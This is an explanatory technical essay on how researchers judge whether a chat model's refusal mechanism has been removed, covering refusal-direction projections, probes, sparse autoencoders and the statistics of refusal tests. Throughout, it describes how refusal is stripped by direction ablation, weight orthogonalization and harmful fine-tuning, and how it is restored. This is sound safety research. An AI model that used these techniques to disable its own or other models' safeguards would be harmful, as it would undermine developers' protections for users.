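# Internal evidence that a language model's refusal mechanism is gone: direction projections, probes, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs

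## What does it mean to say that refusal has been removed from a model?

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. Developers train models to do this, mostly for requests that could lead to harm. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can weaken refusal by editing the weights or training the model further, and models altered this way circulate publicly as "uncensored" versions. Researchers examine a model's internal state as well as its answers to find out whether such a change removed the mechanism behind refusal or only stopped it from affecting the answers. "Removed" can mean at least three different things, and the strength of the internal evidence depends on which one is being claimed.

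### Inside a chat model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input using those weights, so they change with the prompt.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) writes the attention step as x̃ = x + Attn(x), where x is the vector entering the layer, and the result of the MLP step as x̃ + MLP(x̃).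 The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and starts again with that token appended. Because the total is built by addition, it makes sense to ask how much of it lies along a particular direction.

A language model trained only on raw text just continues the text it is given. It learns to refuse later, when developers train it on example conversations or reward the answers they prefer. For example, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on roughly 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with an explicit refusal written by GPT-4o. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts whose answers a judge model marks as unsafe, fell from 6 or 7% to zero.

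The user's words reach the model inside a template, with marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) left out the markers after the request in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%. They suggest that the model detects harm at the last token of the request and settles on refusal at the markers that follow. If so, the information that a request is harmful (the harm signal) is separate from the decision to refuse it. The directions that carry them in Llama 2 are close to unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

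### How researchers score a refusal

The easiest way to measure refusal is to search a model's answers for set phrases. Arditi and colleagues list twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of them. Anyone can repeat the measurement exactly, but *PL-Guard* (2026) calls the method brittle because it also catches caveats and hedged answers.

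The usual alternative to phrase matching is a judge, a second language model that reads the answer and classifies it. Arditi and colleagues used both methods, and the two scores sometimes differed. An edited Llama 3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, in an answer with no refusal phrase and no harmful content. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal and then outlined the break-in it had just declined to help with. Phrase matching correctly detects the refusal wording in that second answer, and the judge correctly classifies its content as unsafe.

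Judges need checking too. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the first judge flagged partial refusals as full ones, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) chose between two judge models by comparing each with 100 human-labelled answers. Without such a comparison, refusal rates are hard to compare across studies, because the scoring method can affect the result. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) scored the same Gemma models on harmless prompts using both a judge and phrase matching, and the judge usually found fewer refusals.

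A third score can be computed without generating an answer. Most models begin their refusals with one of a few tokens, so the score adds up the probability P that the model gives to those tokens as its first token and takes the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A score above zero means that a refusal opening is more likely than all other openings combined. For Gemma, the list contains only the "I" of "I cannot". This single token is enough for the score to work well, but a change in how the model words its refusals would easily make it fail.

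Measuring the probability of a refusal opening detects tendencies to refuse that are too weak to appear in the model's answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured this probability in five models, and training on harmful examples cut it from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely token, a probability of 0.05 would normally produce no refusals. If the model instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, that probability produces a refusal opening about once in twenty answers. Arditi and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, as many evaluations do.

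### Three claims in one word

The *behavioural claim* is that the edited model does not refuse the prompts it was tested on. The *mechanism claim* is that the edited model no longer carries, or no longer uses, the internal signal that produced refusal in the original model. The *permanence claim* is that nobody can easily bring refusal back. People who say that refusal "has been removed" often have evidence for the behavioural claim and leave listeners to assume the other two.

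Guo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can change while its internal refusal signal remains. They took the Llama model that they had trained to refuse everything on their test and trained it on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions. Attack success rose from 0 to 59.6%. They then converted the residual stream after each layer into token scores, as if the model had to answer at that point, and compared refusal words with compliance words. The score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and went higher, so the model tended to comply. These curves are averages over prompts, and the model still withheld an unsafe answer on many of them, so part of the remaining refusal signal may come from those prompts.

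Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal hardly changed when they trained models to accept harmful requests. They trained the models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, until the models also accepted harmful requests they had not seen before.

Evidence on the permanence claim comes from *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Gemma 2 9B that a third party had trained on financial text, which gave harmful answers to 71.83% of 142 finance-related prompts. Without further training, they edited the model's weights to strengthen their output along the original model's refusal direction, and the figure fell to 7.04%. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by only 1.3 percentage points, so the edit had not simply made the model refuse everything.

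Refusal can also be retrained quickly. After the 100-instruction training, ten examples of refusal brought the attack success rate of Guo and colleagues' models back to zero. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports full recovery from a single example. With no change to the weights, forcing the answer to begin with "I'm sorry" cut one model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.12%.

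Guo and colleagues take such fast recoveries to mean that the mechanism was there all along, and they may be right. But a capable model might also learn to refuse from scratch in very few examples. To rule that out, we would need to know how many examples a comparable model needs if it never had refusal training. Easy recovery therefore refutes the permanence claim directly but is only suggestive evidence against the mechanism claim.

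### What a clean output test leaves open

Even a model that refuses nothing in a test may still refuse occasionally. Suppose an edited model refuses none of 200 harmful prompts. If its true refusal rate on such prompts is p, the chance of no refusals in 200 independent tries is (1 − p)^200. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 0.0149, so a true refusal rate of about 1.5% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The formula is standard in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers a side effect.

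If a model refuses none of 100 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its refusal rate is just under 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 prompts with no refusals. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the same number for the opposite case, a model that produces no harmful answers. The more familiar error bar, based on the square root of p(1 − p)/n, doesn't help here because it has zero width when no refusals are observed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows more generally that error bars of this kind are unreliable on small test sets.

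The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, and ten rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than ten different requests. More importantly, the limit holds only for the kind of prompts tested and under the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 2 7B so that no component could write along the refusal direction, then tested it on 159 harmful requests. With the same edited weights, the model complied with 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and 22.6% with the default system prompt. An edited Qwen 7B hardly differed between the two conditions, so sensitivity to the system prompt does not necessarily carry over from one model family to another.

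Published models labelled "refusal-free" can also refuse some prompts. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two official models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, with public "abliterated" versions, from which a third party had deleted the refusal direction. Before studying the models' stock-market decisions, Fafuła checked the labels with six sensitive prompts in Polish and English. The official models refused at or near the maximum rate, and the abliterated ones still refused between 0 and 17%. Fafuła rightly treats this as a check of the labels and not as an estimate of refusal rates. With six prompts, a single refusal gives a rate of 17%, and by the formula above, even zero refusals would be consistent with a true rate as high as 39%.

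Some refusals remain in larger tests too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed the refusal direction from four reasoning models while they answered 487 prompts. The refusal rate fell in every model but never reached zero. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 93.4% to between 3.5% and 7%, depending on where in the text the researchers had extracted the direction. Some of the remaining refusals were unfinished answers, which the researchers counted as refusals.

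More prompts would narrow all these margins but would not help establish whether the refusal mechanism is gone. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that a model may have lost its representation of harm, or may have kept it and stopped acting on it, and that refusal rates don't show which has happened. In the first case the model would need more safety training, and in the second its representation of harm would need to be reconnected to its behavior.

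### Four readouts, and what makes one causal

Hence the interest in readouts, measurements of the internal state itself. Four kinds turn up as evidence that a refusal mechanism is gone.

A projection measures how much of an activation lies along one fixed direction. Researchers find the original model's refusal direction by comparing that model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then project the edited model's activations onto this direction and cite a result of zero as a sign that the refusal signal is gone.

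A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's activations alone whether a request is harmful, or whether the model will refuse it. If the probe fails on the edited model, researchers may infer that the activations no longer contain this information.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label some of these as refusal features. The evidence that refusal has been removed is that the refusal features stay at zero on prompts that used to activate them.

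An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which features influenced which others and finally the output token. The original model's graph may contain a path from features for harm to a refusal. If the edited model's graph has no such path, that is evidence that refusal has been removed.

Any of these readings can correlate with refusal without helping to cause it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives an example from Falcon-Mamba, a language model that works without attention. A probe could identify harmful requests from one internal quantity, the step size. It was not relying on surface wording, since a probe given only surface cues scored an AUROC of 0.54. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Yet the step size did not control refusal. If an edit had removed the harm information only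 from the step size, the probe would have failed, but the model might well have kept refusing.

To show that a signal causes refusal, researchers have to change it and watch the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 chat models. Erasing the refusal direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that refusal is tied to the harm signal in two of four models, OLMo and GPT-OSS, but the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational, while the evidence for OLMo is causal.

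A causal result is also specific to the model tested. Erasing the direction shows what drove refusal in the original Llama 2 7B, but it does not rule out another way for the edited model to refuse. The effect of a system prompt on the edited model is some reason to suspect that it has one.

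## What does a zero projection onto the refusal direction show?

If someone edits a model to delete its refusal direction, a zero projection onto that direction shows only that the edit was applied. The edit forces the projection to zero whether or not the model still refuses, so the zero isn't evidence about refusal.

### How researchers find the direction

The recipe comes from Arditi and colleagues. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the request. For one layer and one token, call the average activation μ for the harmful instructions and ν for the harmless ones. The difference of means is

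r = μ − ν

and dividing r by its own length gives the unit vector r̂. The projection of an activation x is then a single number, p = r̂ · x. To compute it, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results.

Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by testing each one on 32 more instructions of each kind. They wanted a direction that stopped refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model as little as possible. These tests are needed to tie r to refusal, because without them r would only capture whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including topic and tone.

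They found such a direction in 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They suppressed refusal by removing the direction at every layer, and induced it by adding r only at the layer r came from.

### Why the edit guarantees a zero

Removing the direction from an activation means subtracting the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Subtracting r̂(r̂ · x) from x leaves a projection of r̂ · x − (r̂ · r̂)(r̂ · x), which is zero because r̂ has length 1. Arditi and colleagues showed that the same change can be made permanent by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, whose output has no component along r̂. The stream is the sum of everything written to it, so if the edit covers every write, the projection is zero at every layer and on every prompt, apart from rounding error.

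This derivation holds for any direction r̂. The same edit with a random direction would also produce a projection of exactly zero, but the model would probably refuse as before.

The edited Llama 2 models complied with far fewer harmful requests with the default system prompt than without it. Their projection onto a real refusal direction was zero in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference.

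The guarantee doesn't hold if only one layer is edited, because the other layers can still write along r̂. It can also fail in architectures that rescale each component's output, entry by entry, before adding it to the stream. OLMo-3 does this, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, and the rescaling can restore a small component along r̂ that the edit had removed.

A zero is still useful as a check on the edit. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, use it this way. Their direction has to do with pain and not refusal: it separates descriptions of painful situations from matched controls in 25 models. They deleted it from the weights, measured the projection at each layer while the models generated text, and found zero everywhere. Behaviour stayed the same in 24 of the 25 models. (The exception, Gemma 2 2B, began to treat some hostile messages as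 jokes.)

The check also revealed a problem with one variant, in which they removed a different direction at each layer. The projection fell by only about 40%, because the removed directions did not line up with the one they measured, so they put less trust in that variant's behavioural results. They also draw only limited conclusions from the clean edit's null result, because the unedited models showed little distress for an edit to remove.

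### What a zero can leave behind

A small example shows how much can survive at zero projection. Suppose the residual stream has only three entries. At the layer where researchers fit the direction, the harmful average minus the harmless average is (4, 0, 2), so r̂ = (2, 0, 1)/√5. Projecting this out removes the whole difference and the two averages coincide. (By a theorem about linear classifiers, a linear probe trained at that layer would then do no better than guessing.)

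At a later layer the averages differ by (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. Its projection onto r̂ is 4/√5, or about 1.79, and the part along r̂ is (1.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting it leaves

(0, 3, 4) − (1.6, 0, 0.8) = (−1.6, 3, 3.2)

which has length √21.8, or about 4.67. The projection onto r̂ is now exactly zero, yet about 93% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests is still there.

In general, the surviving fraction is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the removed direction and the difference at that layer. Here c is 0.36. Even at c = 0.9, which most people would call close agreement, 44% of the difference survives.

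In a real model, unlike in this simplified example, the later layer works from edited input, so it may compute a different separation than it did before the edit. The separation might shrink or vanish, but the projection onto the old direction would be zero either way.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that OLMo-3 7B still refused harmful requests when its projection onto the refusal direction was zero at layer 16, where the direction was fitted. The experiment projected the direction out of that layer's output at every token while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78, as the model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Removing five random directions in the same way changed no decisions, so the refusal direction did affect the outcome. A zero projection at the fitted layer therefore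 does not show that refusal is gone, though the experiment did not test a zero projection throughout the model, because later layers could write along the direction again.

### The same edit in different models

The same paper also reports a weight edit on three models. The edit removed each model's difference-of-means direction, computed at the last token of the prompt, from the attention and MLP output weights of a single layer, which was chosen separately for each model.

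| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Moral judgement accuracy before | Moral judgement accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.575 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 |

In all three models, the edited matrices produce no output along the refusal direction. Projecting their output onto that direction would therefore give zero for each model, and would not show that Llama still refuses almost half of the requests.

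Llama's result has at least two possible explanations. The edit covered only one layer, so other layers may have kept writing along the same direction, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer. Llama's refusal may also depend on more than this direction captures. In a separate experiment that swapped internal values between matched requests, Llama's refusal drew on a broad range of moral content, while OLMo's drew mainly on harm. The fall in Llama's moral judgement fits the second explanation, because removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. Both explanations could be true, and the refusal rates alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

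Refusals were harder to remove from GPT-OSS-20B. A direction taken at the end of the prompt changed 4% of its refusals into coherent answers, and one taken at the last token of its reasoning changed none. A third direction, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

### When a low projection is no lower than chance

The zeros discussed so far were exact and deliberate, but a projection can also be low without anyone setting it to zero. What counts as low then depends on how many dimensions the activations actually use where the researcher measures the projection.

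The usual measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activations along their principal axes (the perpendicular directions that describe their spread), the ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

PR is 10 if ten axes share all the variance equally, and close to 1 if one axis has nearly all of it. At OLMo-3's decision token, the point in the template where the model is about to begin its answer, PR was 14.7 in a residual stream with 4,096 entries. The values for Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS were between 8.6 and 12.8.

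When so few dimensions are in use, unrelated directions overlap a lot. The projection of a random unit vector onto a k-dimensional subspace has an expected length of roughly √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions in use. For k = 3, that is 0.03 when d = 4,096 and 0.45 when d = 14.7.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* encountered this problem when measuring how much of the refusal direction lies inside a three-dimensional "moral subspace", built from three sets of moral and neutral texts. That quantity differs from the projection of an activation onto the refusal direction, but the same calibration method applies. As a positive control, a case where the score should be high, the paper projected each of the three moral directions onto the space spanned by the other two. At the decision token the control scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null level of 0.557, which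 is the score that 95% of random directions with the same covariance as the activations stay below.

Directions known to be moral scored below the level that chance alone can reach. A low score for the refusal direction at that token therefore doesn't show that the direction is unrelated to moral content. The test does work with directions taken from ordinary text tokens, where the same control scored 0.52 to 0.64 against a null of about 0.26. The paper considers any position with a participation ratio below 30 unsuitable for this kind of test.

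The projection onto the refusal direction can also change for reasons that aren't specific to that direction. The experiment inserted increasingly strong arguments for answering into GPT-OSS's reasoning, and six out of ten refusals turned into answers. The projection moved steadily towards compliance as the arguments got stronger, but projections onto about one in five random directions moved at least as far, because the inserted text had changed the activations in general. Anyone who reports that a projection fell after an edit should therefore also report how far projections onto random directions with the same covariance fell.

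### One direction or several?

A zero projection onto one direction is most informative about refusal if refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that it has more. They searched for directions using gradient descent rather than by subtracting averages. Adding more of a direction had to steadily raise the chance of refusal, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

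They found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … in which the b's are perpendicular and no λ is negative. They also found directions that are independent in a stricter sense than being perpendicular, meaning that removing one doesn't change the model's representation of the other. Perpendicular directions often aren't independent in this sense, because later layers mix them.

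By the second property, removing any single direction in the cone is supposed to make the model answer. The cones therefore don't show that refusal survives the loss of any one direction, though they are sometimes read that way. An editor could stop refusals by removing b₂ while the projection onto b₁ stayed high, so a high projection onto one refusal direction is poor evidence that the model still refuses.

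Wollschläger and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the difference of means, r, captures only refusal. Removing it from Qwen2.5 14B lowered the model's score by 7.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while removing the direction found by their search lowered it by 2.9. The extra loss presumably comes from something else that r captures.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also studied refusals unrelated to safety. They computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 pushed the model towards refusing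 nearly everything, including harmless prompts. The style of refusal varied with the direction. For instance, the direction for human-like requests made the model stress that it is not a person, and the one for incomplete requests made it express confusion.

Removing the safety direction separated the categories of refusal much more clearly than adding it did. When Joad and colleagues projected out the direction at every layer, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or aimed at a human at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, even though the projection was zero for those requests too. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a model can refuse at zero projection, though only for kinds of refusal that the direction was not fitted to.

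They then built one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. On a pooled test set, removing it turned 81.1% of Gemma's refusals into answers, compared with 1.8% for the safety direction. The 1.8% is surprisingly low given how far safety refusals fell in the other test, so the contrast between the two figures is safer to rely on than either figure alone. This contrast still partly supports the single-direction account, because it suggests that one direction can control most refusals if the prompts used to estimate it are varied enough. It also means a zero projection is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts produced the direction.

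The number of refusal directions may depend on how developers trained the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines each harmful prompt's offset from the harmless average. The mean of these offsets is r, which does not measure how they spread around it. Training on refusals with more varied openings can raise the offsets' stable rank (another count of effective dimensions) and make removing the single direction less effective. If so, the single direction in many chat models may be partly due to the stock refusal phrases developers used in training.

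### Zero is not the same as absent

There is also a problem with the number zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that nothing makes the origin of the activation space a neutral point. Typical activations lie far from it, and an ordinary harmless prompt usually has some non-zero projection onto the refusal direction. They therefore measure the amount of refusal from a reference point v₀:

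α = r · (x − v₀) / ‖r‖²

When v₀ is the harmless average, α is 0 for a typical harmless prompt and 1 for a typical harmful one. A function with a constant term such as v₀ is called affine, which explains the paper's title.

If harmless prompts average −3 on the refusal direction and harmful ones average +1, a projection of zero gives α = 0.75, three quarters of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one. If the averages were 6 and 10 instead, the same projection would give α = −1.5, far outside the range in which the model normally works.

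Marshall and colleagues found that setting the projection to zero in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, turned its output into nonsense, while setting it to the harmless average produced fluent compliance. This second kind of edit usually leaves a nonzero projection even though the model has stopped refusing, at least on the prompts tested. Anyone who reports a projection from an edited model should also report the original model's harmless and harmful averages.

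### A model that refuses while its direction goes blank

A defence called INSEP shows that estimating the direction again on the changed model, which might seem to solve many of these problems, can also fail. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to protect models against directional edits by leaving the editor nothing to estimate. They trained a small addition to the weights to bring harmful and harmless activations together along the difference of means, while keeping the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. They recomputed the direction at every training step so that the gap couldn't simply reappear along a new difference of means.

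In Llama 3.2 1B, projection onto the refusal direction at layer 8 originally separated held-out harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.997. After defensive training, a newly estimated direction gave 0.488, no better than guessing. The model kept refusing even when Brugere and colleagues removed this new direction. Its answers averaged 0.032 on a classifier that rates compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, compared with 0.540 for the undefended model under the same treatment. Incoherent output can also score low, but the defended models' replies were at least 95% coherent in all eight models tested.

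Brugere and colleagues say the distance between the averages fell by two orders of magnitude, but it fell by a factor of ten, from about 2.25 to 0.22. The quantity that fell from 5.06 to 0.05 is the squared distance. The score of 0.488 is also the lowest of several estimates. Three separately trained copies scored between 0.533 and 0.594, and a direction estimated from an unrelated set of prompts scored 0.65. The direction had become nearly uninformative, but it still carried a little signal.

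Much more of the difference between the two kinds of prompt remained in other directions. Brugere and colleagues also computed a "whitened" direction, which gives more weight to axes along which activations vary little, so that small but consistent differences count. It still separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. Removing it did no more to stop refusals than removing the difference of means had, with a harm score of 0.036. They conclude that the whitened direction tracks what the prompts are about, because it already separates them at the first layer of the original model, before any processing specific to refusal.

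INSEP shows that a vanished difference of means, even a freshly estimated one, does not imply that the refusal mechanism is gone. But it leaves open whether refusal still has a direction in the defended model. The training covered only the final token of the prompt, and the worst-case harm score rose to 0.328 when the team let an editor choose among the last five positions. The team also did not test a direction optimised on the defended model, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues search for.

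### When the reading is informative

A projection onto the refusal direction is informative when the model was not modified specifically to zero it. If a model stops refusing after further training, for example, its component along the original refusal direction need not disappear, so either a collapse or a signal as strong as before would be a finding. The useful quantity is the gap in projection between harmful and harmless prompts, measured before and after the training and compared with the change along random directions.

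Measuring the projection can also help with a downloaded model whose editing history is unknown. Suppose the editor removed a direction u, and a researcher measures along r̂, estimated from different prompts. If the cosine similarity between u and r̂ is c, the measured projection of a signal along r̂ shrinks to 1 − c² of its original size, or 19% at c = 0.9. A small leftover projection is therefore roughly what a researcher without the editor's prompts would measure after a directional edit, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that refusal survived.

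Estimating the direction again on the edited model is a better test than reusing the old one. In the three-dimensional example, projecting onto the old direction gives zero at the later layer, while projecting onto a newly estimated one gives the remaining separation of 4.67. The new estimate should first be checked for stability by splitting the prompts into separate sets, computing the direction from each and comparing the results. In the undefended Llama 3.2 1B, such estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but after INSEP training the similarity dropped to about 0.8, a sign that noise made up more of each estimate.

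A large and stable fresh difference may reflect a surviving refusal signal or only the model's signal that a request is harmful, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. The difference can't separate the two because a model that answers everything offers no refused requests to average, so the researcher has to compare harmful requests with harmless ones. To tell them apart, the researcher can add the fresh direction to the edited model's activations on harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did with their original models. If the model starts to refuse, it can still turn that signal into a refusal. If it doesn't, the direction may carry only the harm signal, or the researcher may have added it at the wrong layer or too weakly.

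## What does it show when a probe fails, or still works, after the change?

A probe's failure on an edited model shows that one type of classifier can't read one label at one place in the model. If the probe still works, that usually shows that the model still represents harm, which it can do without being able to refuse. How much either result shows depends on how the researcher trained the probe and which controls they ran.

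### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, records one activation x for each prompt, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b. The probe's score for a prompt is

s = w · x + b

Logistic regression, the most common method, converts the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss over the training prompts, where the loss is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The language model's own weights don't change.

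A projection onto the refusal direction has the same form, with w fixed in advance and b = 0. A probe is more flexible because its w can be any direction that separates the two labels, so it can easily get a good score by accident. With 200 prompts and thousands of entries in each activation, a linear probe can almost always separate its training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its score on prompts held out of training is meaningful.

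Researchers usually report AUROC, which needs no threshold. They can also set a threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed, then count how many harmful prompts exceed it. A classifier can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.939, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 30.4% of the harmful prompts. A few harmless prompts with very high scores barely lower the AUROC, because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but they raise the threshold, so fewer harmful prompts exceed it.

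### Choosing the label and the place

A probe can be trained to predict whether a request is harmful or whether the model refuses it. In most test sets the two labels nearly coincide, because the original model refuses the harmful requests and answers the rest. After the edit, the model answers harmful requests too, so the labels no longer match. In practice, a new probe trained on a model that no longer refuses is a harm probe, even if it is called a refusal probe, because there are no refusals left to label.

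A probe's result also depends on where in the model it is applied. For Falcon-Mamba, the attention-free model mentioned earlier, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports probe AUROCs on carefully matched prompts of 0.99 at a block's output, 0.95 at the step size, and 0.79 and 0.78 at two other quantities computed inside the block. A researcher who probed only the last two would have thought the harm signal much weaker than it is.

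Token position has a similar effect. Llorente-Saguer fitted one harm direction on activations pooled over a whole prompt and another on the last token of the chat template, where Arditi and colleagues' method usually finds the refusal direction. In the same layer of the same model, the two directions were about 73° apart on average, although both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well.

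### Old probes and fresh probes

A probe trained on the original model keeps its weights when it is tested on the edited model. If it fails there, the information may have disappeared, or it may still be there along a different direction.

An old probe can fail even when the model still represents harm, as Llorente-Saguer's results for Gemma 3 1B show. The harm direction turned by 73° between the base model and the chat model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model, while a direction fitted on the chat model caught 75.1%. The change was ordinary chat training, not the removal of refusal, but an old probe would fail in the same way if an edit had rotated the representation.

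The directional edits in the same study affected the old probes less. The harm direction rotated by 11° to 42° between the chat models and their abliterated versions, and using the old direction lowered AUROC by at most 0.003. The old direction still worked in Llama 3.2 1B, where the rotation was 42°, so a large angle between the old and new directions doesn't prove that an old probe has stopped working.

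Testing whether the information is gone requires a new probe trained on the changed model. That probe's failure is weak evidence unless the same procedure, with the same number of prompts, produces a working probe at the same place in the original model.

### When a failed probe repeats the zero projection

As before, let μ be the average activation for harmful prompts and ν the average for harmless ones. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if μ and ν differ. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the probe's score, including the logistic loss. (A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.)

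The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The average loss on harmful prompts is therefore at least the loss at their average score, w · μ + b. The same holds for harmless prompts and w · ν + b. If μ = ν, the two average scores are equal, so the probe's loss is no lower than if it gave that score to every prompt.

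For the other half, take a logistic probe that ignores the activation and always outputs π, the share of prompts that are harmful. The gradient of its loss with respect to w is

π(1 − π)(ν − μ)

If the averages differ, the gradient is not zero, so a small step in w lowers the loss. This means a constant guess is optimal only when the averages are equal.

The refusal direction is usually the difference μ − ν between the two average activations at one layer and token. Projecting it out at that site makes the averages equal, so a new logistic probe trained on the projected activations has to fail. The zero difference of means and the failed probe are therefore the same fact and shouldn't be counted as two pieces of evidence. Like the zero projection, the probe's failure is guaranteed whether or not the model still refuses.

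The guarantee is exact only for a projection applied to the activations at that site. If the editor also changed the weights of earlier layers, the site receives different values, and the averages there can differ along some other direction. A newly trained probe could then succeed, so its failure would be a real finding.

### What the theorem leaves open

Two sets of activations with equal averages can be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, along some direction, every harmless prompt scores 0, while 90% of harmful prompts score 1 and 10% score −9. Both averages are 0. Logistic regression would give this direction no weight, because any weight that reduced the loss on the harmful prompts at 1 would increase it at least as much on those at −9. But a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. A threshold at 0.5 would classify 95% of a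 balanced set correctly. The theorem doesn't limit AUROC or accuracy, because neither is a convex loss.

Nonlinear probes can readily recover an attribute that a linear method has erased, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) warns. For example, if the harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them. But the product of the two entries is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. This matters for refusal because the model's later layers are also nonlinear and could use information that a linear probe misses.

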